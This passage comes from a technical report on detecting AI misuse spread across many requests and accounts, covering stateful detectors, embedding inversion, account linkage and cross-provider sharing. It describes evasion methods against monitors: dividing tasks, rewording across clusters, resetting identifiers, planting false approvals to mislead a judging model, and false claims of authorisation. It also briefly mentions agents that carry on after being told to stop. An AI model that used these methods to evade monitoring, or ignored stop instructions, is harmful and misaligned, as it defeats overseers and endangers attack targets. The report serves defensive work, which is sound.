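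None of the ten policies stayed within those limits and also stopped the attacks. One policy did nothing, two scored each request alone, and the other seven, including a version of TwinGate, had some form of memory. On types of task new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time within two attempts. The study assumes that attackers have accounts the provider cannot link, and that many harmless users want exactly the same parts. Both assumptions favour the attacker, but neither is far-fetched in computer security.

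### The licensed security tester

Suppose a bank hires a licensed firm to break into its network and report the weaknesses. The firm's tester asks a model for help mapping the bank's systems, finding flaws, trying credentials and showing how much data an intruder could reach. Together these requests describe an intrusion, because the tester is carrying one out. The bank agreed to this in a contract that does not appear in the requests.

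Reading more of a series of requests may show that a network administrator who asked one alarming question is harmless, but it makes a security tester look more suspicious. The tester can tell the model that the work is authorised, but the extortionist of August 2025 and the espionage group of November 2025 told Claude the same thing.

Some details of a series of requests might help distinguish a security tester from an attacker. A tester should stay within the systems named in the contract and should never write a ransom note. But the two can still be hard to tell apart. One attacker in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws, from two companies the attacker had infiltrated and extorted.

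Sun, Zhao and colleagues put a price on this ambiguity. To stop a divided task, a defender has to block at least one necessary part. If harmless users ask for the same part and nothing distinguishes them, the defender has to block them as well. Let *D* be the number of harmless requests that the defender would have to block to stop every attack, and *B* the number it is willing to block. The lowest success rate to which it can hold the attacker is then

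1 − *B*/*D*.

If there is one harmless request for each of the 365 parts, a defender must block 91 harmless requests, or 25% of them, to stop all 91 tasks. If the defender will block only 1% of harmless requests, the attacker's success rate is 96%. A classifier that better identifies what each request provides can't improve on this, because the result already assumes that the defender knows this exactly.

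The defender is better off when testers work for months from the same recognisable accounts and attackers use new ones, because it can then treat the two groups differently with little disruption to the testers. However, an attacker using a testing firm's stolen key would be trusted as much as the firm.

The false alarm rates from the agent experiments do not show how often a monitor would wrongly flag security testers. The harmless traffic in those experiments came from ordinary coding and web tasks, and the monitor's rules forbade hacking puzzles only so that the researchers could measure detection. A provider could match the 1.47% rate overall and still interrupt most of its security-testing customers. The provider needs evidence from outside the requests to clear a tester, such as a check of the firm's identity or confirmation from the bank.

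## What a detector has to remember

Even OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) has to retain some information to detect behaviour over time, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia considers detection from derived data workable and notes that security teams have relied on it for a generation.

Whatever the detector carries forward is its state. Write *x_t* for request number *t*, and *s_t* for the state after that request. The detector updates its state by some rule *f*:

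s_t = f(s_(t−1), x_t)

The detector raises an alarm when its state meets a condition, such as a number passing a threshold. In a single-request check, *f* does not use the previous state, s_(t−1).

Everything the detector can use from earlier requests has to be in the state s_(t−1). If an attacker and an ordinary customer leave identical states, the detector can't use their earlier requests to tell them apart, and neither can someone who steals the states. A more detailed state therefore tends to improve detection but weaken privacy, although a badly chosen one can expose customers without catching many attackers.

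| Detector state | What it can catch | What it misses | What it reveals about the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | Floods of requests, repeated blocked attempts | Slow misuse | How busy the account is, how often the provider blocks it |
| Running score | Many mildly suspicious requests | Requests that look no worse than anyone else's | How suspicious the account looks overall |
| Category flags | An unusual combination of activities | Whether the activities concern the same target | What kinds of work the customer does |
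| Fingerprints or embeddings | Near-copies, or requests on related subjects | Parts of a task with little in common | Whether the customer sent a given text, and sometimes the text itself |
| Written summary | Different requests that serve one purpose | Details that the summary omits | The subject of the work, perhaps with names |
| Full text | Anything a reviewer could work out from the requests | Facts outside the requests, such as a contract | Everything the customer sent |

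### Counters

*ClawSentry* (2026) describes a security monitor for AI agents that keeps counts for each session, including recent high-risk events and tool calls. By default, it raises its risk level when an agent calls one tool 10 times within five seconds or makes 60 calls of any kind within a minute. In its benchmark configuration, high-risk events drop out of the count after 300 seconds.

Rules like these are suited to detecting fast campaigns such as the 2025 espionage operation. They miss anyone who works slowly, and they flag customers who legitimately process a large batch of documents.

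A count of requests uses no content, so a provider can keep it under zero data retention (ZDR). A count of blocked prompts depends on what a classifier found in the content, which makes it derived data. To count events within a time window, the detector has to store the time of each recent event as well as a total. Even a list of times can be sensitive if it shows, for example, that a law firm's mergers team worked through the night before an announcement.

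### A running score, worked through

Suppose a classifier flags 1% of ordinary customers' requests and 5% of an attacker's. One flag means little because ordinary customers far outnumber attackers. But the detector can add up the evidence for each account in a single number that starts at zero.

A flag is five times as likely to come from an attacker's request as from an ordinary one, so each flag adds the natural logarithm of 5, or 1.609, to the score. An unflagged request is slightly more likely to be ordinary, so it adds ln(0.95/0.99), which is −0.041. (Logarithms let the detector add where it would otherwise have to multiply.) The attacker's score changes on average by

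0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.041 ≈ 0.041

per request. If the provider sets the threshold at ln 1000, or 6.9, the attacker reaches it after about 167 requests, of which the classifier has flagged about eight. An ordinary customer's score falls by about 0.025 per request.

Some ordinary accounts will still cross the line by bad luck. Without the logarithm, each ordinary request multiplies the account's evidence by 5 with a probability of 1%, and by 0.95/0.99 with a probability of 99%. The average multiplier is 0.05 + 0.95 = 1, as in a fair bet. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000, because a better chance would make the average outcome worth more than the stake. By the same reasoning, an ordinary account has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the line, however many requests it sends.

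With a million ordinary accounts and 100 attackers, the provider should therefore expect up to 1,000 false alarms. The flag that pushes an account over the threshold can overshoot it by at most ln 5, so the expected number is between 200 and 1,000 if the accounts stay active indefinitely. If the provider also catches every attacker, between 9% (100 of 1,100) and 33% (100 of 300) of its alarms would be correct.

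Investigating each flag separately would give far worse results than keeping a running score, and most of the difference comes from storing one number per account. If every account sent 167 requests, the provider would have to investigate 1.67 million false flags and 835 correct ones, or about one correct flag in 2,000.

The provider can also raise the threshold to ln 100,000, or about 11.5. It should then expect at most 10 false alarms, so more than 90% of alarms would be correct if it still caught all 100 attackers. But each attacker would get about 279 requests before the alarm instead of 167. An attacker who needs only 50 requests would usually finish before the alarm at either threshold.

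These figures assume that the classifier flags 1% of each ordinary account's requests. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the million accounts belong to licensed security testers, whose requests it flags as often as an attacker's. The testers' scores then rise as the attackers' do and eventually cross the higher threshold too, so the share of correct alarms falls back to about 9%.

A long history of ordinary use can also delay detection. After 10,000 ordinary requests, an account's score is about −247. A thief who then steals the account's API key could send more than 6,000 requests before the score reached the threshold of 6.9 (ln 1000). The usual remedy is to stop the score from falling below zero, but an ordinary account that stays active will then eventually cross any threshold. At ln 1000, an account's false alarms are guaranteed only to be at least 1,000 requests apart on average, so a provider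 with busy customers would need a much higher threshold.

Alternatively, a detector can give old evidence less weight over time. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for financial AI agents, keeps a session risk score that decays over time, and uses the last five scores to decide how thoroughly to check the agent's next step. Decay limits how long one day of suspicious activity counts against a customer, but it also lets a patient attacker wait for the score to drop.

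Someone who sees only the latest running score can't tell which requests the classifier flagged. But if the provider logs the score after every request, each flag shows up as a jump of 1.6, and the log becomes a dated record of suspicious requests.

Statistics more elaborate than a running sum may not improve detection much. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared sequential hypothesis tests, which accumulate evidence step by step, with an alarm that goes off the first time a safety score passes a fixed threshold. The sequential tests caught more wrong solutions to mathematical problems, but much later than the fixed threshold, which raised its alarms about halfway through a solution. On harmful material, the sequential tests caught more in one dataset and the fixed threshold caught more in the other.

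The quality of the classifier mattered more. At comparable false alarm rates, a classifier trained for one of the datasets caught nearly all the harmful outputs in it, while Llama Guard caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations in the other. But Llama Guard reread the whole conversation so far at each turn, so the full text served as memory even though the alarm rule kept none. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a detector can do without memory.

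### When flags carry no evidence

The running score works only because the classifier flags the attacker more often than other people. If it flagged 1.1% of the attacker's requests instead of 5%, and still flagged 1% of everyone else's, a score recalculated for those rates would rise by about 0.00005 per request. The attacker could then send about 141,000 requests before the score reached ln 1000.

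If an attacker's requests are flagged at the same rate as an ordinary customer's, each flag adds ln 1, or zero, to the score, so the score never changes. If the flags are also independent of one another, no other calculation on the flags can help, because the two series are statistically identical. An attacker who carefully divides a task across requests comes close to this case. The detector then has to find evidence in how the contents of the requests fit together, so its state has to preserve that information.

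A provider could preserve a little of it with category flags, which record whether an account has ever asked about topics such as network scanning, password testing or moving data out of a network. Ten yes-or-no flags distinguish 1,024 combinations, and some combinations are much rarer among ordinary customers than any single flag. But the flags do not show whether the network and the passwords belong to the same organisation. In a normal month, thousands of administrators would ask both questions in Aleah Houze's example, one about a software weakness and one about remote access. Anyone who obtained the flags would also learn what each customer works on.

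*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tests how well compact signals from a single conversation can reveal that it is harmful. The signals are how far the conversation has drifted from its opening subject, how many sensitive names and details have accumulated, and whether the model is refusing less often. The benchmark has 1,200 synthetic conversations of eight user turns each, and every harmful conversation is matched with a harmless one of the same length on a similar topic. The table gives results for the 240 conversations kept for testing. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

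| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the signals | 0.598 |
| Small neural network using the peak value of each signal | 0.787 |
| Recurrent neural network following the signals turn by turn | 0.993 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the full conversation | 1.000 |

On these figures, a detector that follows a few signals in order does almost as well as a model that reads everything. But the conversations came from templates, and a version of the recurrent network that used only the drift signal also ranked them perfectly, so the networks may have learned traces of the templates. The recurrent network, trained only on synthetic data, scored 0.919 on a harder test of 750 attack conversations written by people and 222 ordinary ones. Of two safety classifiers that read the full text, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, so reading the text did not guarantee a better score.

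On conversations that gradually gathered facts about a person, the weighted sum had an AUC of 0.159, much worse than guessing. It counted names without recording whose they were, and the software recognised more names in the harmless counterparts, which discussed famous people such as Marie Curie, than in the harmful conversations about fictional private individuals.

These signals also protect privacy less than their size suggests. The detector has to keep names to avoid counting the same person twice. The software also needed the full text of the conversation, because it recalculated all the signals from it at every turn. This took 73 milliseconds with eight turns and 1.7 seconds with 128.

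### Fingerprints and embeddings

A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a text or an image. With an ordinary cryptographic fingerprint, changing one letter gives a completely different code, so the detector can recognise only exact copies. Other methods give similar codes to similar inputs.

Researchers first used stored fingerprints in this way to protect image classifiers. An attacker trying to find an image that fools a classifier often submits many slightly altered copies. In their 2025 benchmark paper, Brown and colleagues cite a 2020 defence by Chen, Carlini and Wagner that compares each new query with stored codes of earlier ones and looks for runs of near-copies. They also cite a 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues, which found that such defences were not yet secure. An attacker who adapts to the defence can make queries different enough to avoid a match.

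Nobody can reconstruct a document from a short fingerprint, but anyone who already has the document can check for a match, as they can with an embedding.

Embeddings let a detector group requests by meaning, even when the wording differs. The monitor that Brown and colleagues tested on distributed agent attacks in 2026 uses them as follows:

1. An ordinary single-conversation monitor gives the new request, together with its context, a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
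2. The system computes an embedding and finds the nearest cluster of earlier requests, from any account. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
3. It stores the request and its score in the cluster, leaving out duplicates.
4. If the request looks suspicious enough, or the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to refuse the request.

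The system compares each new request with one average embedding per cluster instead of every earlier request, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, one setting of the monitor caught 85% of campaigns while interrupting 4.3% of harmless conversations. A monitor that looked at single conversations had to interrupt 9% of harmless conversations to catch as many campaigns.

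The embeddings are used only to find related material, and the final decision depends on the stored text of suspicious conversations. The experiment is therefore evidence for keeping selected text, organised by embedding, but it does not show that embeddings alone would be enough.

Six testers who could see how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to get past it. They found that rewording could spread one campaign across neighbouring clusters, so the team compared each request with several related clusters. They also found that keeping more ambiguous items for longer made the detector worse by causing false alarms. The team fixed this by removing duplicates and passing on only the most suspicious items. In the final analysis, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but hardly more often as a single conversation grew beyond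 a few thousand words.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model is a list of 1,536 numbers. At four bytes per number, it takes up about 6,100 bytes. That is nearly 90 times the size of a 70-character prompt, which takes up 70 bytes, so the embedding has ample room to preserve the prompt's wording.

Much of a text's wording can be recovered from its embedding. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) traces this work back to Song and Raghunathan, who recovered the words of a text without their order. In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, in which one model guesses the text from the embedding and a second repeatedly revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the original. The best version recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (tokens are words or parts of words).

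*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to newer commercial models, using 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories and up to five rounds of correction. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly in two of the categories, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
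|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| mistral-embed (Mistral) | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (an older open model) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Inexact reconstructions still tended to be close in meaning to the original, except for short pieces of computer code. The health-related prompts may have been easier because many follow a common pattern, such as asking about a disease's symptoms. These prompts were not medical records, and Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often reconstructions preserved names or numbers. Their figures also cover only one method, trained once for each embedding model, so a better method might recover more.

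Long texts should be harder to recover word for word. The embedding of a forty-page contract has 1,536 numbers, as many as the embedding of a single question, so most of the wording cannot fit. Someone might still be able to recover the subject and perhaps the parties. The results for single sentences are the relevant ones for a detector that stores an embedding of every short prompt.

According to the survey in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every method of recovering text from embeddings needs either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. Zero2Text, a method from 2026, needs only the ability to query the model, with no leaked texts or special training. Keeping the embedding model private therefore makes a stolen database harder to exploit, but the provider can still query the model, and so can an intruder who gains access to both the database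 and the model. Adding random noise to the embeddings is another proposed defence, though enough noise to hide the wording may also obscure the similarities that the detector relies on.

### Written summaries: Clio

A written summary can record what a customer was trying to do without keeping every sentence. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses summaries to study conversations that its staff do not read. Claude writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups the descriptions by their embeddings. Claude then writes a title and summary for each group. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final automated check removes any summary that still contains private information.

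Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known subjects to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A check of its output for 5,000 real conversations found no groups with private data. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is not a major obstacle to summarising everything.

Clio also detected misuse spread across accounts. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. Tamkin and colleagues report that simpler tools that look for matching strings would have missed several of these cases.

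Anthropic turned off some of Clio's privacy protections for safety work, because investigators may need to find groups too small to appear in a study of general usage, such as five accounts working together. Safety runs keep these small groups and skip the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The published privacy results therefore apply to a different configuration from the one used to catch misuse.

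Clio finds patterns that many conversations share, and Tamkin and colleagues do not consider it useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. It also worked from stored conversations, and Anthropic excluded trusted organisations with ZDR agreements from the analysis. To use this approach under ZDR, a provider would have to summarise each request as it came in and then delete the text.

It would then have to decide in advance what the summaries should mention. Anthropic, which has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, had a similar problem in 2026, when it let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations. The groups wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and Anthropic found that poorly worded questions could produce misleading categories. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. In a detector, a summary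 such as "help with a network script" might omit the one address that links the request to another account's, and nobody could recover it.

Summaries can also leak private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical conversations mixed into real public ones. The test assumed an outsider who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, could see the published summaries, and could add conversations to the data. The outsider recovered the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when confident. The success rate was lower when the system processed many more conversations. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

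Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but commented on how feasible the assumed attack was. A team from Imperial College London later audited the data from the 2026 pilot and could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an outsider who plants conversations. A detector's internal summaries would be less exposed than published ones, because the outsider could not read them. But the experiment also shows that text in a conversation can influence the model that summarises it, so an attacker could use such text to mislead a detector. In tests of the clustering monitor, people tried to mislead the model that makes the final decision by planting false approvals, and the monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions.

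### How much text to keep, and for how long

A detector that keeps text doesn't have to keep all of it. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues first gave a classifier only each user's most recent prompts, fewer than 100 at a time. This worked when about half the prompts were harmful, but an attacker could send many harmless prompts so that the harmful ones were no longer among the most recent.

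They then kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from each simulated user's history of 10 to 400. This raised the AUC of the Llama Guard version they had trained on similar attacks only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79. They reported a larger gain from a general model with 70 billion parameters, which was better at working out how the prompts were related. This method still scores each prompt on its own, so it may keep the wrong 30 if every part of a task looks ordinary.

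When all the parts of a divided task are in one conversation that the customer's software resends each time, the provider may not need to store anything between requests. Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors for this case in 2025. These monitors judge the conversation as it develops instead of judging each message alone. Brown and colleagues report that the 2026 clustering monitor caught all 29 sessions in which testers divided a task within a single conversation.

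Long agent sessions take more computation to monitor this way, because a second language model has to read every step. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) replaced the second model with a small recurrent classifier that reads the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The classifier updates its state with every token, as in the formula for *s_t*. They trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of agent sessions and set it to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. It detected 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. Running the classifier on an extra graphics processor slowed the main model's output by 0.6%.

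A provider can discard this kind of state when the session ends, so the state is compatible with ZDR. But then nothing remains to connect the session with the next one. If the provider kept the state for that purpose, it would be storing data derived from the customer's text, and would have to find out how much of the text someone could recover from that data.

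## Linking activity across accounts and companies

Linkage is the decision that two requests come from the same actor, which may be a person, a group or a piece of software. A detector can combine evidence only from requests that have been linked. Detection is the separate decision that the linked activity is harmful. In Aleah Houze's example, linkage connects the question about a software weakness to the later one about remote access, and detection must distinguish an administrator asking them from an intruder.

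Missing a link makes one campaign look like several light users, while a false link can merge two colleagues' innocent questions into a pattern that neither of them produced.

| Level | Evidence that joins requests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Session | A conversation reference, or earlier messages sent again | A new session starts with no history |
| End user | A label that the customer attaches | The provider has to trust the customer's labels |
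| API key | The key itself | Many people, or a thief, may use one key |
| Organisation | The contract, the bill and the list of keys | A large company has thousands of unrelated users |
| Several organisations | Payment methods, internet addresses, timing, similar prompts | Attackers can vary these, and innocent people share some of them |
| Several providers | Details that the providers exchange | Each provider sees only its own traffic |

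Even linking requests within a session depends on how the developer wrote the software. OpenAI monitors some models for misalignment, such as an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. On the Responses endpoint, the monitoring system can detect that a request continues an earlier conversation, and block the next step, if the developer's software carries the context forward in one of three supported ways. Otherwise, the system can still send alerts but does not stop the conversation automatically.

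### OpenAI's safety identifier

In the contract-review example, the software company can attach a code for each lawyer, which OpenAI calls a safety identifier. It can have up to 128 characters and should stay the same for each user. OpenAI recommends creating it by hashing the user's name or email address, or turning it into a cryptographic fingerprint. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* describes a similar label, also optional and hashed.

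The identifier lets the provider act against one user without cutting off the customer's other users. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier. It may currently do this over suspicious biological or chemical activity. It cannot unblock an identifier, even one it blocked by mistake.

If the customer omits identifiers, OpenAI may have to act against the whole organisation. An organisation that repeatedly crosses high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. Misuse by one user of the contract tool could therefore cut off the service for every law firm.

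Omission also weakens detection. On average, an attacker's request raises the running score from the previous section by 0.041, and an ordinary customer's request lowers it by 0.025. If the whole software company shares one score, that score tends to rise only when the attacker sends more than about 37% of the company's traffic.

A customer that keeps changing its users' identifiers erases each user's history. The attacker in that example took about 167 requests to set off the alarm, so if the identifier changed every 50 requests, the score would usually reset to zero before the alarm went off. A user's history can also be split by accident, because identifiers do not carry over between OpenAI's APIs or sessions. If a developer forgets to pass the same value to the image endpoint, one user looks like two. A blocked user may also register again under another name, and OpenAI leaves the customer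 to prevent that.

Resale puts another company between the provider and the user. OpenRouter hashes its customer's label for a user together with other data, and sends the resulting identity to providers that require one. Requests without a label share one identity per account, so a block triggered by one user can affect everyone on that account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar service for passing labels to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

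These companies have a reason to supply accurate labels, since doing so protects their other users, but a secret reseller has a reason to falsify them. Because customers create the labels, a reseller can assign many labels to one person or a single label to many people.

### A campaign with thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic treats it as misuse when an outside laboratory does it covertly and on a large scale. In the largest case in its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators it links to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. At the campaign's peak, they sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns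 targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The peak averaged about 850 requests per account per day, which a busy programming agent might also send. Volume was even less revealing when Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Anthropic in ten days. It used a network of 5,380 accounts, an average of five or six requests per account per day.

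The Alibaba-linked requests had more distinctive content. Each contained the same inserted prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. A fingerprint of that prompt would have matched across accounts without anyone reading the rest of the request.

Anthropic also relies on evidence about the accounts. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes earlier campaigns by three Chinese laboratories, involving about 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. Anthropic linked the accounts using IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. For Moonshot, one of the three laboratories, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

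When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used in the Alibaba-linked campaign, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. They had disguised the first pool with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary households' internet connections.

Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several laboratories used the same proxy services. One network in the February disclosure ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Two accounts in such a network may have only the proxy service in common, so a detector that treated the network as one actor would attribute the laboratories' activity to ordinary users.

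The reported size of a campaign also depends on linkage. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators of 25,000 accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Outsiders cannot check this count or the later one, which covers a different period and may also include traffic that Anthropic had since linked to the campaign.

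### Comparing one customer with another

A provider can notice the same prompt in thousands of accounts only by comparing those accounts. If each customer's records are stored separately, a system that reads one store at a time can link requests within a customer but not between customers. A campaign that spreads the innocuous parts of a task across 50 organisations, with a few parts in each, then looks like 50 harmless customers.

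When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their new systems, they did not say whether the systems close this gap. In its August 2026 preview of Private Safety Processing (PSP), OpenAI listed bad actors who "coordinate across accounts" among the risks and described automated review of "related interactions", but did not specify whether requests from two different customers can count as related. In its September announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), Anthropic wrote that data has to be "correlated across time and accounts", but did not specify whether an account could be one employee's login or a separate company.

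Linking activity across customers affects privacy as well as detection, because the system has to compare data derived from one customer's content with data derived from another's. A law firm might accept automated review of its own records but object to this comparison.

Cloud platforms divide the records further. Pogorelec reports that when customers use EFS through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed deployment, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the whole data flow stays in its environment. Even under ordinary 30-day retention, Anthropic leaves records from Bedrock with Amazon and those from Google's platform with Google. The proxy networks that Anthropic described in February used both Anthropic's own API and outside cloud platforms, so one campaign could leave records with several companies.

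The gap may be narrower in practice. Zero data retention (ZDR) requires approval, and an account opened with a false name and a stolen card would normally be on ordinary terms. Under those terms OpenAI, for example, logs content. The gap matters most when an attacker obtains approval or works through approved customers, perhaps with stolen keys. Approval does not keep everyone out, as Anthropic lists "ZDR abuse" among the ways state-linked users doing biological research evaded its controls.

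### Account metadata and keyed hashes

A provider can find many links without reading any content. For example, even under ZDR, it can notice that 40 new organisations are paying with the same card. This takes little extra work because the provider needs payment records anyway.

Matches on IP addresses or payment details can be false. A mobile network may put thousands of subscribers behind one IP address, an accountant may pay the bills of a dozen unrelated businesses, and a stolen card links the thief to the card's owner. Card matching also misses attackers who buy a new virtual card for every account.

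When two companies compare records, neither wants to hand over its customer list. Suppose providers A and B each list the payment cards used by suspicious accounts. A's list contains cards P, Q and R, and B's contains Q, S and T. If both hash the card numbers and exchange the hashes, the hash of Q appears on both lists.

An ordinary hash protects the other cards poorly, because anyone who obtains the hashes can hash likely inputs and look for matches. Hashed IP addresses can be easy to recover this way. IPv4, the older and still common kind, has about 4.3 billion possible addresses. One graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes a second, enough to try them all in under five seconds.

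A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so a thief who steals only the codes cannot test guesses. But A and B must use the same key for their codes for Q to match, so each can still test guesses against the other's list. For example, A could hash the number of card S, which is not on its own list, and learn that B suspects an account that used it.

A shared key also gives each person a lasting pseudonym that every holder of the key can recognise. Safety identifiers can make people recognisable across businesses even without a shared key. If two businesses hash the same email address with the same standard function, they send OpenAI the same identifier, and OpenAI could recognise the person at both. OpenAI asks only that identifiers be stable within an organisation, so a business can prevent the match by adding its own secret key to the hash. But then nobody can use the identifier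 to follow an attacker from one business to another.

Providers could in principle also use keyed hashes on content. Software could read each customer's records in place, pick out rare details such as the address of a system being probed, and compare only the hashes between customers. This would link accounts working on the same target, including legitimate ones such as a bank's own security team and the testers it hired. A common address would match thousands of unrelated customers. The provider, which holds the key, could also search for any address it chose, and the hashes would be derived data held outside the customer's storage.

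### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items their lists share without giving either party a list it can test guesses against on its own. In one method, each party raises numbers to its own secret power, and the order doesn't affect the result. For example, cubing a number and then raising the result to the seventh power gives the same answer as doing it in the opposite order.

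Suppose a public rule turns the cards in the same two lists into the numbers 2, 3, 7, 6 and 16. A's secret power is 3 and B's is 7. After each calculation, the providers keep only the remainder from dividing the result by 47.

| List | Card | Starting number | After the owner's secret power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| A | Q | 3 | 27 | **21** |
| A | R | 7 | 14 | 24 |
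| B | Q | 3 | 25 | **21** |
| B | S | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| B | T | 16 | 32 | 9 |

1. A sends 8, 27 and 14 to B. B applies its own power and returns 12, 21 and 24 in the same order.
2. B shuffles its list and sends 25, 4 and 32 to A in the new order. A cubes them and gets 21, 17 and 9.
3. A finds 21 in both sets of results. It was second on A's list, so A knows that B also has card Q.

A has seen S and T only after B disguised them. With numbers this small, A could try every possible power, but real systems use numbers so large that this is impractical. A still learns how many cards B has. B learns about the match only if A reports it or they swap roles and repeat the process.

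A dishonest provider can still add guesses to its list and see which ones match, but each guess has to go through the other provider, which can limit the length of the list. If the two shared a hash key instead, the dishonest provider could test billions of guesses privately.

Private set intersection finds only exact matches, so it cannot link a card that is used only once. A match on a stolen card still points to its owner as well as the thief. If the providers compared all their customers instead of a short list of suspects, each would also learn which of its customers used the other's service. The method hides only the entries that do not match, so the privacy of customers who are not suspects depends on what the providers agree to put on the lists.

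### Sharing threats between providers

Providers already exchange information about misuse they find. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. Partners who had seen the same actors helped Anthropic attribute some of the February campaigns.

A fraud case in Anthropic's September report involved several providers. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users they were talking only to people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for invented personas in two weeks. Another company's model suggested replies for hired workers, and an image model produced profile pictures. No single exchange revealed the deception, and each provider handled only part of the operation. Anthropic told the other companies how the studio had used their models. It also published web domains and a server address, the kind of technical traces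 that Kevin Beaumont had found missing from its 2025 espionage report.

Such indicators can harm bystanders even if they don't include any prompts. A residential proxy uses a household's IP address. If every provider blocks that address because one reported it, the household could lose access to all of them without learning why. Sharing indicators only after detection also can't reveal a campaign split so finely among providers that none of them suspects its own part.

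### What identity checks can replace

If a provider knows who opened each account, it has fewer links to infer. In the earlier example, closing an account after 20 blocked attempts did little against an attacker with 50 accounts that the provider could not link. If each account required a different verified person or company, the attacker would need 50 identities. The provider can also link accounts by verified identity without comparing prompts.

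Weak identity checks achieve little, since the proxy networks already used false identities and stolen cards. OpenAI advises developers to make users register and log in, and says that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces risk further. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It can also require proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

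Checking identity only for suspicious accounts spares most customers, but the provider has to notice suspicious activity first. Checking everyone at sign-up avoids that delay, but it means collecting identity documents from people who have done nothing suspicious and excluding some who lack them.

For sensitive biological work, Anthropic argues that providers need both evidence of a user's legitimacy and some retained data. The argument supports Anthropic's own retention policy, but identity checks do leave gaps that only monitoring can fill. A verified customer can still misuse a model, and anyone who steals that customer's API key is treated as verified. A check on a business also doesn't cover the thousands of end users behind its key.

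## Limited safety signals and who acts on them

When a detector links a series of requests and flags them as harmful, someone has to be told and decide what to do. A provider that has promised not to read the requests can't pass them to its own investigators. Its automated systems can instead send a safety signal, a limited output such as a category and a severity, without the content of the requests.

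Suppose an employee of an engineering firm spends a week using a model to probe a competitor's network. A log would hold every prompt and response from that week, including the harmless ones. A summary might read "the user mapped a competitor's network and then tried a list of passwords". The safety signal would contain only "cyber misuse, high". A report would come later, after an investigator had found out who sent the requests and whether the competitor had agreed to a test. The signal is only a reason to start that investigation. OpenAI warns customers in its documentation on misaligned agents that a flag does not establish that a user broke a rule or that an agent disobeyed its instructions.

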